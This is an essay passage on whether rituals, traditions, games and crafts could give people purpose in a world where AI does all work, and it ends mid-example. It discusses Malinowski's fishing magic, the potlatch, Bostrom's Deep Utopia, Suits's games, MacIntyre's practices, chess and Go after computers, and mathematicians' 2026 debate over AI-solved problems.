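Comfortable people also seek out hardship. *The Martyrdom Effect* (Olivola and Shafir, 2011) reports five experiments in which people would give more to a cause when they expected to suffer while raising the money. Charity marathons depend on this effect. A society where nobody has to endure hardship could therefore still have ordeals, but only if people wanted them.

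### Magic on the open sea

Anxiety is the only proposed mechanism that clearly depends on the risk of something going wrong. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski lived in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, during the First World War. In *Magic, Science and Religion* (1925), he described two kinds of fishing there. In the sheltered lagoon, men could fish safely and reliably by stunning the fish with poison, and they used no magic. On the open sea, where canoes could sink and shoals might not appear, they performed elaborate rites. Malinowski concluded that people turn to magic when knowledge and skill cannot guarantee the result.

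The two kinds of fishing also differed in other ways. A seagoing canoe needs a disciplined crew, and rites may help to organise one. The open sea was also more dangerous, and its catch was less predictable. Someone with a secure income would not need to worry about a poor catch but would still face the risk of drowning.

In the 1970s, John Poggie and colleagues studied New England fishermen to separate the effect of danger on ritual from that of the size of the catch. The fishermen's taboos, such as never turning a hatch cover upside down, mostly concerned safety, and men who stayed at sea overnight reported more taboos than those who came home every day. *Eco-psychiatry and Environmental Conservation* describes how fishermen's wives in the Sundarbans, the tidal forests of the Bay of Bengal, fast by day and pray until their husbands return. Tigers killed 325 fishermen on the rivers there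 between 1975 and 1985. This example illustrates the link between danger and ritual more than it tests it, because it includes no comparison with wives whose husbands have safe jobs.

A. R. Radcliffe-Brown, another anthropologist, objected that rituals also create anxiety. A sailor who believes that a rite protects the boat will worry about having done it wrong. To support Malinowski's theory, researchers need to show that rituals calm people as well as that frightened people perform them.

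Richard Sosis and Penn Handwerker found that, during the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, reciting psalms was linked to lower anxiety among religious women who stayed within range of the rockets, but not among those who had moved away. The psalms may have eased only anxiety about a danger the women could not control.

Experiments have given less clear results. In 2020 Martin Lang and colleagues reported that, after preparing a stressful speech, Hindu women in Mauritius who performed their usual temple ritual became calmer than those who sat quietly. A later preregistered experiment, *Effects of predictable behavioral patterns on anxiety dynamics*, used ritual-like actions without the religion. Anxiety scores fell by 5.5 points, but the researchers could not tell whether they fell further than in the comparison groups. *Dance for the dead*, a study of a Japanese festival, suggests that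 ritual may calm only people who are already anxious, in which case people in a safer society would have less use for it.

People would still lose family and friends in a very rich society. For *Mourning ritual participation, subjective well-being and prosocial behaviour among the Luhya people* (2025), Asatsa, Ringen and colleagues surveyed 261 people in western Kenya who had lost someone within the past year. Those who took a larger part in traditional mourning reported greater wellbeing and more willingness to help others. One man said the days felt lonely, but the stories neighbours told around the fire at night kept the family laughing. Other customs caused distress, including one that marks the bodies of men who died childless.

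It is hard to show that funerals relieve grief. *How do Funeral Practices Impact Bereaved Relatives' Mental Health, Grief and Bereavement?* reviews observational studies; five found benefits and six found none. Pandemic restrictions on funerals offered a rough test, and *Restricted Mourning* found similar levels of grief among people bereaved before and during the pandemic. Those who found the funeral comforting had fewer symptoms, but those who attended had more, probably because the closest relatives are the most likely to go.

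Therapists use ritual too, for example by asking patients to hold a farewell ceremony. *Ritual in Therapy for Prolonged Grief* (Wojtkowiak, Lind and Smid, 2021) reviewed 22 studies and found that nearly all the treatments helped, but most of the studies did not measure the ritual's effect separately from that of the rest of the therapy.

### Rituals that wealth paid for

Malinowski's theory predicts that people will perform fewer protective rites as life gets safer. It has little bearing on weddings, feasts and processions, which people often hold more of when they can afford them.

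The potlatch of the Pacific Northwest is the most famous case. Among the Kwakwaka'wakw of coastal British Columbia, a chief claiming a name or rank invited guests to witness the claim and gave them presents. The anthropologist Helen Codere showed in *Fighting with Property* (1950) how these gifts grew as the fur trade and wages from salmon canneries brought in money. A host gave at most a few hundred blankets early in the nineteenth century and many thousands by its end.

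Potlatches also grew for reasons other than wealth. Imported diseases killed most of the population, leaving more ranks than people with an undisputed claim to them. Warfare had also ended, and Codere thought rivals competed with gifts instead. In the 1960s other anthropologists argued that potlatches had once served as a kind of insurance, feeding groups whose salmon runs had failed. That may explain how the custom began, but not why it grew so much once people had wages. Canada banned potlatches from 1885 to 1951, but families held them in secret, and their descendants still hold them.

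The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's population in 1348 and 1349. Labour became scarce, and real wages roughly doubled over the following century. Ordinary people spent some of the extra money on parish guilds, whose members kept candles burning before a saint's image, held a yearly feast, and buried and prayed for one another. The historian Gervase Rosser thinks England had perhaps 30,000 guilds by the end of the Middle Ages. Only a minority of those that reported to the government in 1389 promised money to members who fell on hard times, so insurance was not the main attraction of most of these guilds.

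Parishes also rebuilt their churches on a grand scale, especially where people grew rich from wool and cloth. Another historian, Ronald Hutton, found in churchwardens' accounts that seasonal festivities multiplied too.

But plague kept coming back, so people also feared dying suddenly. They thought prayers would shorten a soul's time in purgatory. At Long Melford in Suffolk, donors used money from the cloth trade to build a magnificent church and had inscriptions carved around the outside asking passers-by to pray for them. Much of their motive was fear of death. The guilds ended because the government dissolved them in 1547, after Protestants had rejected purgatory, not because of prosperity.

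The potlatch raises a difficulty for post-scarcity societies. A gift of a thousand blankets honours the guests because blankets are expensive. If machines made blankets for nothing, a host would have to give something still scarce, such as land or years of personal effort.

### Making traditions on purpose

In *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger collected cases of supposedly ancient customs that were fairly new. Hugh Trevor-Roper's chapter credits the modern kilt to an English Quaker who ran an ironworks in the Highlands in the eighteenth century. David Cannadine's chapter shows that much of the British monarchy's ceremony dates from the decades after 1870. The English carol service with nine lessons is also fairly new. It began in Cornwall in 1880, and its most famous version, at King's College, Cambridge, began in 1918.

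A tradition can be invented deliberately and still move people a century later. Hobsbawm expected such inventions to be most common when society changes fast and old customs no longer fit, which could happen if work disappeared. But he thought the new traditions had filled only a small part of the space that old ones had left in people's private lives. Most of his examples were backed by a state, school or army that could make people attend until the custom took hold.

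East Germany's *Jugendweihe* is a good test of what happens to a ritual when the pressure to take part stops. Freethinkers created this secular coming-of-age ceremony in the nineteenth century. From 1954 the communist government promoted it as a rival to church confirmation, and nearly every 14-year-old eventually took part. After that government fell, tens of thousands of teenagers still went through the ceremony each year. Few people in the region belonged to a church, and by then the teenagers' parents had gone through the ceremony too.

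The Sunday Assembly, a congregation without God, had no state support. Two British comedians, Sanderson Jones and Pippa Evans, started it in a former London church in January 2013. People sang pop songs, heard a talk, sat in silence and stayed for cake. It spread to about 70 congregations in several countries. In a 2019 article in *The Atlantic*, Faith Hill reported that only about 40 were left, and that monthly attendance had dropped from around 5,000 in 2016 to 3,500 in 2018.

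The meetings themselves seem to have worked. Asatsa and colleagues cite a London study in which Sunday Assemblies and Christian services both improved people's mood and made them feel closer to one another. Getting people to come back and do the organising was harder. Volunteers were short of time and money, and abundance could provide both. But members also had no strong reason to come when they would rather stay in bed, and having more free time would not change that.

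The philosopher Byung-Chul Han thinks the modern mind itself is hostile to ritual. In *The Disappearance of Rituals* (2019), he argues that repeating rituals makes time habitable, as a house makes space habitable. People who perform a ritual accept a form that they didn't choose and that expresses nothing personal about them. But a society focused on production wants novelty, and one that prizes authenticity wants everyone to express a unique self, so set words and gestures look empty. As a result, Han says, people communicate a great deal without forming a community.

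Han offers little evidence, and football does not fit his argument well. It is thoroughly commercial, yet every week thousands of people sing words they did not write and wear the same colours as the people around them. Weddings fit better, since many couples now write their own vows.

Han would doubt that ending the need to work would help ritual, even if the pressure to produce is what destroys it, because he thinks people have made that pressure their own and treat even their bodies and free time as projects to improve. Losing jobs could also strengthen the wish for self-expression. People who can no longer answer "what do you do?" with an occupation may be keener to show what makes them different, and less willing to say the same words as everyone else in a ritual.

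## Tradition as a source of tasks that cannot be delegated

Rituals may be among the few tasks that people in a very rich society could not hand over to machines. This matters to Bostrom (2024), who asks in *Deep Utopia* what people would live for once nobody needed their effort for any practical purpose.

Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument, rather than predicts, that AI is safe and that people use it wisely, and then asks what would be left to do. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he compared practical needs, such as earning the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton because they give people's lives a shape. He wondered whether people would turn into contented "pleasure blobs" without them.

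### When leisure loses its point too

In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". Bostrom thinks a society could cope with it by educating people for leisure and encouraging hobbies, conversation, the arts and spirituality, which is close to what Keynes hoped for. The larger problem is "deep redundancy", which would affect leisure as well. Nobody would need to jog for their health if microscopic machines could condition their muscles overnight, or go to Italian classes if an AI could edit the language into their brain.

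Editing a brain would be much harder than replacing an office worker. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says a machine would have to read up to trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encode, and change them without disturbing what the person already knows. Until machines can do that, anyone who wants to understand a scripture or play the organ will have to study.

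Parenting is the most uncomfortable example. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, quotes Bostrom's suggestion that, with good enough machines, you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". In the interview with Bi, Bostrom replies that a robot might be better at the job and still lack something, because continuing a relationship between two particular people has value. This argument supports a father whose daughter already loves him, though he would still have to decide how much worse his care could be before the relationship no longer made up for it for her. The argument is weaker for a newborn, who has no relationship to continue.

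### Bostrom's five defences

Bostrom offers five "rings of defence" against emptiness, each of which adds something to a life without practical needs.

| Defence | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Feeling good | A safe treatment that keeps someone blissfully happy |
| Experience texture | Something worth feeling good about | Understanding quantum physics, or looking at a beautiful landscape |
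| Autotelic activity | Doing things for their own sake | Walking the dog |
| Artificial purpose | A goal that someone adopts so as to have something to strive for | Climbing Everest on foot when a machine could put you on the summit |
| Sociocultural entanglement | Reasons that come from other people and a shared culture | Making a gift by hand, or keeping up a family custom |

Bostrom thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly, and that it might turn out to matter most. But pleasure gives nobody a reason to do anything. Artificial purpose does, as long as the goal limits the means. A golfer aims to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a machine that drops it in doesn't help. This kind of purpose is weak because the golfer made up the goal. If they abandon it, nobody is worse off, and they can quickly adopt another.

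Tradition and ritual matter most for purpose because they can give people reasons to act that they did not invent. Suppose a woman wants her brother to be happy, and he wants her to sing at his wedding. A machine with a better voice cannot do this for her. Bostrom thinks traditions often work the same way on a larger scale. If people built robots to perform a community's rituals, he says, the community would not be continuing its tradition.

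### Testing the argument

The reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Some traditions, relationships and promises call for a particular person to do a particular thing.
2. If a machine does it instead, nobody has done what was called for.
3. The person has a good reason to do what was called for.
4. So the person has something worth doing that no machine can do for them.

Some traditional tasks may be easier to delegate than they seem. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander gives fasting on Yom Kippur as an example of something no robot could do for us. But rich people have paid others to fast for them. An English text on penance from around the year 1000 explains how a powerful man can complete a seven-year fast in a few days. He finds twelve men to fast for three days, then 840 more to do the same, for a total of as many days of fasting as there are in seven years. English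 bishops had condemned the idea in 747, so Christians disagreed about whether a fast could be delegated.

Other religions allow substitutes for some acts and not for others. A Muslim too ill to travel to Mecca can send someone else on the pilgrimage. In Jewish law a father can appoint an expert to circumcise his son, but nobody can eat the Passover matzah for him. Tricycle's *Bad Buddhists, Good Robots* describes efforts to build robots that perform rites in place of people, partly because a machine has no greed or hatred to taint the outcome, which would make it a better celebrant than a person.

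Whether a machine can take over a rite seems to depend on what people think the rite is for. If it is meant to produce a result, such as rain or a blessing for the dead, a tireless machine might produce more of it. If it is meant to express gratitude or obedience, the person who is grateful or obedient has to do it. Religions usually contain both kinds of rite. Their authorities would have to decide which is which, and some might well accept machines.

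Some acts that cannot be delegated still take almost no effort. Bostrom describes a purpose as something worthwhile that requires sustained work and several of a person's abilities. Lighting a candle on the anniversary of a death hardly qualifies. Pharmacies in Israel already sell pills meant to make the Yom Kippur fast easier, and a perfect pill would leave only the act of not eating. A boy preparing for his bar mitzvah may spend months learning to chant a passage of scripture. If a machine could put the chant in his head overnight, he would still have to stand up and sing it, but he would no longer need months of practice. To keep its members busy, a tradition would need rules about how they prepare as well as who performs.

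### Purposes created as a favour

People could also give each other purposes deliberately. Bostrom suggests that you might adopt a wish for a friend to do a certain thing, or arrange to be happier if they do it. A friend who cares about you then has a real reason to do it. In Alexander's version, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. Alexander finds the scheme "a little gimmicky", and Bostrom himself calls the simple two-person case "a bit hokey".

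Something is wrong with the Everest pledge, but the fact that someone made up its purpose to be helpful can't be the whole problem. Parents ask small children to help with the cooking even though it then takes twice as long, and the children are right to think they helped make dinner. People in Gramatneusiedl likewise valued the jobs the state had created for them.

The trouble with the pledge is that the climber could help much more easily by saying, "Please stop being sad about this." If people can adjust their own feelings, that would solve the problem in a minute, and insisting on the climb would be perverse. A daughter who wants her father at her school play is different. She didn't form that wish just to give him something to do, and removing it from her brain would not be a kind response.

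A purpose given to someone as a favour can become an ordinary one. Suppose somebody founds a choir mainly to give lonely neighbours something to do. Ten years later, the other altos rely on one woman to hold their line, and the concert will be worse without her. The founder's motive no longer matters much to her. Alexander thinks the World Cup is a more natural version of the Everest pledge, because a whole community cares how its team does, and none of the supporters started following football to give the players a purpose.

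### Suits's utopia of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that in a perfect world there would be nothing left to do except play games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". More exactly, a game has four parts:

- a goal that you could describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole
- the means that the rules allow
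- rules that forbid more efficient means
- players who accept those rules because they make the game possible

The Marginalian (2026) quotes Suits's remark that needless obstacles are irrational anywhere except in a game, where they are essential.

In Suits's utopia, machines can supply a house as soon as someone thinks of one. A man who builds his own is therefore taking on an unnecessary obstacle, and is playing a game even if he doesn't call it one. The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), distinguishes such "games by default" from "games by design", which people invent as games.

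Christopher Yorke, whose dissertation *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay* (2018) examines the whole theory, thinks nobody can say what the utopians would play. According to Danaher's account of a related paper by Yorke, Suits allows no harm or wrongdoing in utopia, which rules out boxing and games of deceit such as Diplomacy. Utopia would also exclude boring games, including games of pure chance, noughts and crosses, which anyone can solve, and even chess, which people would have endless time to master. The remaining games would be unlike any we know, and Yorke doubts that we can sensibly aim for a life we can't picture.

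Danaher replies that perfect medicine could heal a boxer's injuries, that bluffing is not lying when everyone has agreed to a game of bluff, and that a steady supply of new games could prevent boredom even if each eventually became dull. These replies are good, but Danaher also raises a worry that may be more serious than Yorke's. People seem able to turn wants into needs without limit. Once they had food and shelter, they might pursue status just as urgently, and the games would become contests for rank like those that already preoccupy leisured elites.

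Danaher's proposal in *Automation and Utopia* is more hopeful. He treats human obsolescence as an opportunity and thinks we should hasten it at work. But he accepts that automation also threatens people's achievements and attention outside work, according to his summary in IEET's *Automation and Utopia is now available*. People could try to stay useful by merging with machines, but he finds this less attractive than it first appears, because it is risky and might only postpone the problem. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people stop trying to be needed and pursue activities whose stakes they know are artificial. A chess club would qualify, so the activities need not involve a headset. According to Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, he expects such a life to preserve human agency and stability, let people choose among many different utopias, and keep a meaningful link with the real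 world.

### How a ritual differs from a game

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that religions are already virtual-reality games, in which believers gain points by praying and lose them by sinning. If he is right, every congregation could exist in Danaher's utopia, and tradition would give people no kind of purpose that they couldn't get from a game such as golf.

The comparison overlooks why people keep the rules. Suits's players accept rules for the sake of the activity the rules make possible, as a golfer does in choosing not to carry the ball to the hole. People who fast on Yom Kippur do so because they believe God commanded it, or because their parents and grandparents fasted. They do not usually think of fasting as a slow way to get something they could have had faster, and most observant people would be puzzled by the idea that they keep the fast in order to have a fast to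 keep.

Games and rituals also differ in who can change the rules and in what it means to quit early. Four friends playing golf can agree to ignore a bad first shot, but they can't agree to postpone Yom Kippur by a week because it clashes with a vacation. A golfer who gives up at the ninth hole has only lost a game, while a healthy person who breaks the Yom Kippur fast at noon has done something wrong by the standards of the tradition.

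Unlike most games, a ritual doesn't need an uncertain result. Alexander suspects that perfect knowledge would ruin many sports. If a computer could work out from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much he would lift next year, there would be little reason to hold the contest. People who attend an Easter service already know how it ends. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described how the Gahuku-Gama of New Guinea took up football and made it a ritual by playing as many matches as it took for both sides to finish level.

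A game can also become something like a tradition. A family that has played the same card game every Christmas for fifty years might feel that skipping it would let down the grandfather who taught them. That would give them a second reason to play, of the kind people have for keeping a tradition.

### Keeping a tradition in order to have something to do

A person with nothing to do might take up a strict religion because it would fill the week. The tradition may not bind someone who knows they joined for this reason. If their only reason for fasting is to have a demanding task, they have set themselves an unnecessary obstacle, and by Suits's definition they are playing a game. They would have no reason to refuse a more absorbing game.

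Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagines utopians who build houses and do science for the challenge. They come to feel that a life of mere games is scarcely worth living, and then persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones and that solved scientific problems still need solving. People who revived old customs to escape emptiness could deceive themselves in a similar way.

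The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that some states of mind are by-products, which people cannot get by aiming at them. Trying hard to fall asleep keeps you awake, and trying hard to feel needed may keep you from feeling needed. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, Chapman (2026) argues that searching for meaning defeats itself because it distracts people from the meaning in what they are already doing. He expects meanings to change more than disappear if AI does everything better than people, and thinks many people might be happy in an improved village life.

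One reply is that obligations do not depend on why people took them on. A man who promises to visit his aunt every Sunday because he wants a reason to leave the house is still bound by the promise, and his aunt will still expect him. Joining a congregation creates similar obligations, since other people start to count on the new member to read the lesson or make up a quorum. Motives also change with practice, as they do in marriages that began for the wrong reasons.

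This reply works for what members owe one another, but it is less convincing about what they owe a god or their ancestors, because a promise to someone you don't believe in is hard to take seriously. The convert's children would find this easier, because they would grow up with the fast as something their family does and might never ask what it was for.

### Whether the religion has to be true

Alexander asks what would happen to religion if people became intelligent enough to find out which one, if any, is correct. He thinks Bostrom's appeal to ritual would fail if the answer were atheism. If one religion turned out to be true, worship would lose its faith and mystery, and going to church would be "no more meaningful than doing our taxes". He also doubts that people could pray without unmet needs, or repent if they could use technology to remove sinfulness from their minds.

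The comparison with taxes underestimates what people do when they feel certain. Late medieval Christians were so sure of purgatory that some kept what amounted to accounts of their prayers and good works, yet the parishioners of Long Melford still built a splendid church. Christians have also traditionally expected the saints in heaven to see God directly and keep praising him. Carlson, in *Grasshopper Theology*, suggests that game-playing might be compatible with the world to come, if players cared more about striving than about results.

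Asking for things is only one kind of prayer. A person with no needs could still give thanks, and might have more reason to. The point about repentance is harder to answer, because someone who had edited out every bad impulse would soon have nothing to confess, but it applies only where people can redesign their own minds. In a society that was merely rich, people would still be unkind to each other, fall out with their brothers and lose their parents, so they would still have most of the troubles they now take to church.

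If no religion is true, some rituals, such as prayers for forgiveness, would lose their purpose because there would be no god to forgive anyone. Others would still have a purpose, and Alexander allows that an atheist might honour a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong the dead, but most people feel that breaking a deathbed promise is worse than breaking a New Year's resolution.

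Rituals can also belong to a people without God having commanded them. In the twentieth century Rabbi Mordecai Kaplan founded Reconstructionist Judaism on the view that Jewish observances are the customs of a civilisation and that God did not literally dictate them. The movement still exists but has stayed small, and strict rules seem to have done little to help secular communes last. So a tradition can give people reasons to act without being entirely true, but people seem willing to do less for it when they know that it isn't.

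### Subtle values

Bostrom thinks people may have many reasons for action that they hardly notice at present. He calls these quiet or subtle values, and they include honouring ancestors, upholding traditions and giving one's life or friendships a beautiful shape. He says urgent needs hide these values as the sun hides the stars at noon, and that people would see the values better if nobody were hungry or in danger.

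This could mean two things. Suppose visiting a grandmother's grave is worth 2 to you and sitting with a sick neighbour is worth 50. Sitting with the neighbour is the better use of your afternoon. Once nobody is ill, visiting the grave may be the best use of it, although the visit is still worth only 2. The claim is hard to dispute on this reading, but a life of such afternoons may still seem slight compared with one spent saving neighbours.

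Bostrom also makes the stronger claim that people should come to give subtle reasons more weight, just as our pupils widen at night to take in more light. This has some merit, since parents of healthy children aren't wrong to care intensely about a birthday party even though other parents are sitting in hospitals. But a wider pupil doesn't make a star brighter, and Bostrom would need a further argument to show that the visit to the grave has become more important and not just easier to notice.

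Entertainment, like urgent needs, can draw people's attention away from tradition. Television already fills much of people's free time, and if entertainment keeps improving, people with no pressing needs could still seldom think of their ancestors.

### How much purpose a good life needs

Hammerton complains that Bostrom never explains how to weigh one value against another. Life in Bostrom's utopia might lack meaning but contain immense pleasure and beauty, and the book gives readers no way to judge whether that is a good exchange. Hammerton also objects that the book lacks a proper conclusion. These are fair criticisms of a book of some five hundred pages, although Bostrom says he wanted to prepare readers to think about the question more than to settle it.

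Part of the dispute concerns what makes a life meaningful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life requires being oriented towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Bostrom accepts that people whose effort is useless would not meet this requirement, but he asks why loving and appreciating what is good isn't enough. In his own theory, meaning comes from an "encompassing transcendental purpose", roughly one that covers much of a person's life and comes from beyond it. Hammerton finds this theory plausible but notes that Bostrom does not defend it systematically against its rivals.

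Tasks that nobody can delegate offer another answer to Metz. If it is good that a tradition continues, and only its members can continue it, then a woman who teaches her grandson the family's prayers produces something valuable that no machine could. She passes Metz's test only if the tradition is worth continuing. Some traditions are cruel, and the fact that only their members can continue them does not make them worth continuing.

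Perhaps people need less purpose than Bostrom's question implies. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), another review, notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and treats contact with other people as the main source of purpose. A monk who has spent decades learning to stop striving would worry less about utopia than a retired surgeon would.

Robin Hanson raises a more basic doubt on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He writes that Bostrom asks how people much like himself would want to live, although the future will probably contain far more capable creatures with very different values. Hanson thinks it quite unlikely that people like us will stay rich, peaceful and in control for long. He adds that people from other times and places would find little in Bostrom's book about what they wanted, such as honour, conquest or countless descendants.

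Bostrom can partly answer the complaint about values, since respect for ancestors and loyalty to custom are among the oldest and most widespread human concerns. He can't offer conquest to everyone, because somebody has to lose. He could also say that a question may be worth asking even if its assumptions are unlikely to hold. But Hanson's point about change is awkward for anyone who relies on tradition. A grandmother's last request may move her grandchildren deeply but mean nothing to descendants a thousand years later whose way of life she could not have imagined.

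### Places where help is withheld

If made-up purposes are too weak, a society could restore real ones by withholding help. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia does not apply, which was Alexander's favorite idea in the book. A climber who fell into a crevasse in such a zone could not be rescued by a machine and might die. Alexander extends the idea to Amish-style farms for people who want to escape utopia, where they go hungry if the corn fails, and to places where people forget whether God exists so that they can have faith again.

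Need inside a zone would be real even though the zone was a choice. If a farmer's barn burned down in November, the family would depend on their neighbours' grain to survive. Mutual aid and prayers for rain would serve their old purposes again.

But everyone would know that the hunger could end if somebody opened the gate. Alexander asks what should happen when the climber in the crevasse changes her mind and begs for help. If rescuers come, the danger was never quite real, but if they don't, they let her die for an agreement she no longer accepts. He suggests a safe word, and wonders whether the law should allow zones without one. People would have to settle that among themselves, which he takes as a sign that politics might be another source of meaning in utopia. Children born in a zone would raise a harder problem, since they would face hunger or untreated illness without having chosen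 either.

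## Craft and learning when machines do both better

A potter can throw bowls by hand even if a machine next door makes better ones for free, whereas a climber who wants real danger needs somebody to switch off the rescue machines. Whether the potter would still have good reason to bother depends on what she gets from the work. Accounts of skilled activity by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre and the sociologist Richard Sennett suggest she might get a great deal. Chess players have lived with superior machines for almost thirty years, and mathematicians began to experience something similar in 2026.

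### Practices and skill

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre defined a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, in which people gain certain goods by trying to meet those standards. He counted farming as a practice, but not planting turnips. Goods are internal to a practice if people can get them only by engaging in it, or in something very like it, and can recognise them only through experience. Money and fame are external goods because people can get them in many other ways.

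In MacIntyre's example, an adult gives a child sweets for playing chess and extra sweets for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, cheating makes sense. If she comes to enjoy the analysis and imagination that chess demands, she gains nothing by cheating. Internal goods are also easier to share than prize money, because a new idea in the opening benefits everyone who plays, not only the winner.

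A machine that makes a product cheaply removes the external reasons for making it by hand and leaves the internal ones. This makes William Morris's hope of pleasure in work more precise. But many practices exist to meet somebody else's need. A difficult diagnosis can be deeply satisfying, but medicine aims at the patient's recovery. A doctor who insisted on making the diagnosis when a machine would do it better would fail by medicine's own standards. Pottery and chess don't have this problem, because nobody suffers if people do them less well than a machine.

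A carver may enjoy his work less once he knows a machine could do it. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) builds an economic model of this possibility. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the carver would want £100 a day for dull work but accepts £80 for carving because people need what he makes. A machine that costs £90 a day to run could not compete with him. But once it exists, he feels less needed and wants £95. The machine's owner can now undercut him and make a profit, even though the old arrangement was cheaper and he was happier with it. An invention can therefore make money for its developer and leave people worse off. The model assumes that the meaning of a task depends on whether a machine could do it, which is probably truer of carving for customers than of carving for oneself.

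In *The Craftsman* (2008), Sennett described craftsmanship as the wish to do a job well for its own sake. He thought people developed skill through long repetition with difficult material, which taught them to look for problems as well as solve them. He worried that architects who let software do their drawing would not get to know a site the way they would by drawing it repeatedly by hand. The computer-aided plans for one development in Atlanta, for example, included outdoor cafés where it was too hot to sit for much of the day.

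Sennett studied under Hannah Arendt but thought she underrated how much people think while they work with their hands. He also believed almost anyone could become a good craftsman. If he was right that skill comes from repetition, learners have to do many things that a machine could already do better. An apprentice joiner, for example, won't learn to cut a good joint by letting a machine cut the first thousand.

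### Chess after computers

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player, but people have kept playing. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, and ten million of them used it on a single day the following month. The daily figure is a better measure of how many people play, since many register and never return. Tournament chess has grown more modestly. The American federation had a little over 80,000 members in the late 1990s and somewhat more than 100,000 in the early 2020s, roughly in line with the country's population growth.

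The boom in online chess shows that a game can thrive when machines play it better than people. It doesn't show that machines caused the boom, which owed a lot to the pandemic and to the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*. Machines did help a little, by finding players an opponent at any hour and showing them their mistakes afterwards.

In most chess, taking advice from a computer during a game is cheating, and playing sites work hard to catch it. The international correspondence chess federation, however, allows players to consult computers. Almost every top-level correspondence game now ends in a draw, and playing well is mostly a matter of managing software. The ban on computer help protected the internal goods of over-the-board chess, much as Suits's theory of games would predict.

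Some people still lose heart when machines outdo them. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He explained that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Other professionals learned from AlphaGo. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves from seven decades of professional Go. They found that the quality of play had hardly changed for most of that time but improved markedly after AlphaGo, and that players tried more new moves.

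Chess is a favourable case for the hopeful argument, because nobody ever needed what a chess game produces. Two friends can also still play chess after two computers have played a brilliant game, whereas once a person or machine has proved a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

AI began to solve famous mathematical problems in 2026. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A week later, people used the model's ideas to settle an unrelated problem. This delighted Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, who described it in Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026), a panel discussion recorded in July. By September, AI had also solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. Gans noted in *The Mathematicians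 are struggling* (2026) that many mathematicians, instead of celebrating, worried about how the solution had come about.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration arguing that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (posted in Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). In the past, solving a famous problem almost certainly took a new insight. Other mathematicians would discuss and simplify the solution for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies use the problems as a benchmark and often rush to announce solutions without properly explaining them or crediting earlier work. If true-or-false answers arrive faster than people can absorb them, solving a problem is no longer evidence that anyone understands it.

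The medallists also worried about students, whose supervisors often give them problems mainly to develop their skills. Elsewhere, Tao describes good open problems as a resource that AI is mining and could exhaust (quoted in Willison, 2026). Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would damage a long tradition of open science.

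*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,200 people had signed the statement by 16 September. One response is by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who thinks the objections "will not age well". He points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than one person can absorb. He compares proving theorems to finding longitude, once a celebrated problem that satellites have made trivial.

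The comparison works for people who just want the answer, such as a ship's captain who needs to know where the ship is, or an engineer who may only need to know that a theorem is true. It is less convincing for people who wanted to work the answer out themselves.

In the other response, the mathematician Levent Doğan accepts that understanding is the goal but asks why mathematicians have rewarded something else. Departments count papers, and postdocs get jobs based on their publication lists. Doğan argues that mathematicians built this system and can hardly blame machines for efficiently producing what it rewards. The charge is fair, though it supports the medallists' claim that the proxy no longer reliably indicates understanding.

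### What mathematicians want from mathematics

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that mathematicians want different things. Some care most about understanding and see problems as a way to reach it, while others, including Gowers, lean towards solving problems and see understanding as the means. He did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong.

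People who strive to be first in their field probably have the most to lose. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). Being first is partly an external good in MacIntyre's sense, because when one person is first, everyone else loses. The pleasure of solving a hard problem is internal, but it may be difficult to work for three years on one that a machine could solve within a week.

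Gowers tells a story that suggests how much can survive. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case of cubes. He did not know that Euler had proved that case more than two centuries earlier. He wrote down the cubes, took the differences between neighbours, and then took the differences of those:

- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- first differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- second differences: 12, 18, 24
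- third differences: 6, 6

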